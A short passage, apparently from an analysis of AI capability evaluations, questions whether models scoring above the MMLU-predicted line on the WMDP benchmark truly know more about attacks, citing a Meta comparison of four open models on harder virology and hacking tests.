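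This doesn't settle whether ordinary models' small departures from the line mean anything. A model that scores 4 points above it might know an unusual amount about attacks, or it might be good at answering multiple-choice questions on technical subjects. One way to find out would be to check whether, among models with the same MMLU score, those with higher WMDP scores also do better on harder tests, such as troubleshooting in a virology laboratory or hacking competitions. Meta's comparison of four open models gives reason for doubt, because neither WMDP score reliably predicted results on the harder tests.
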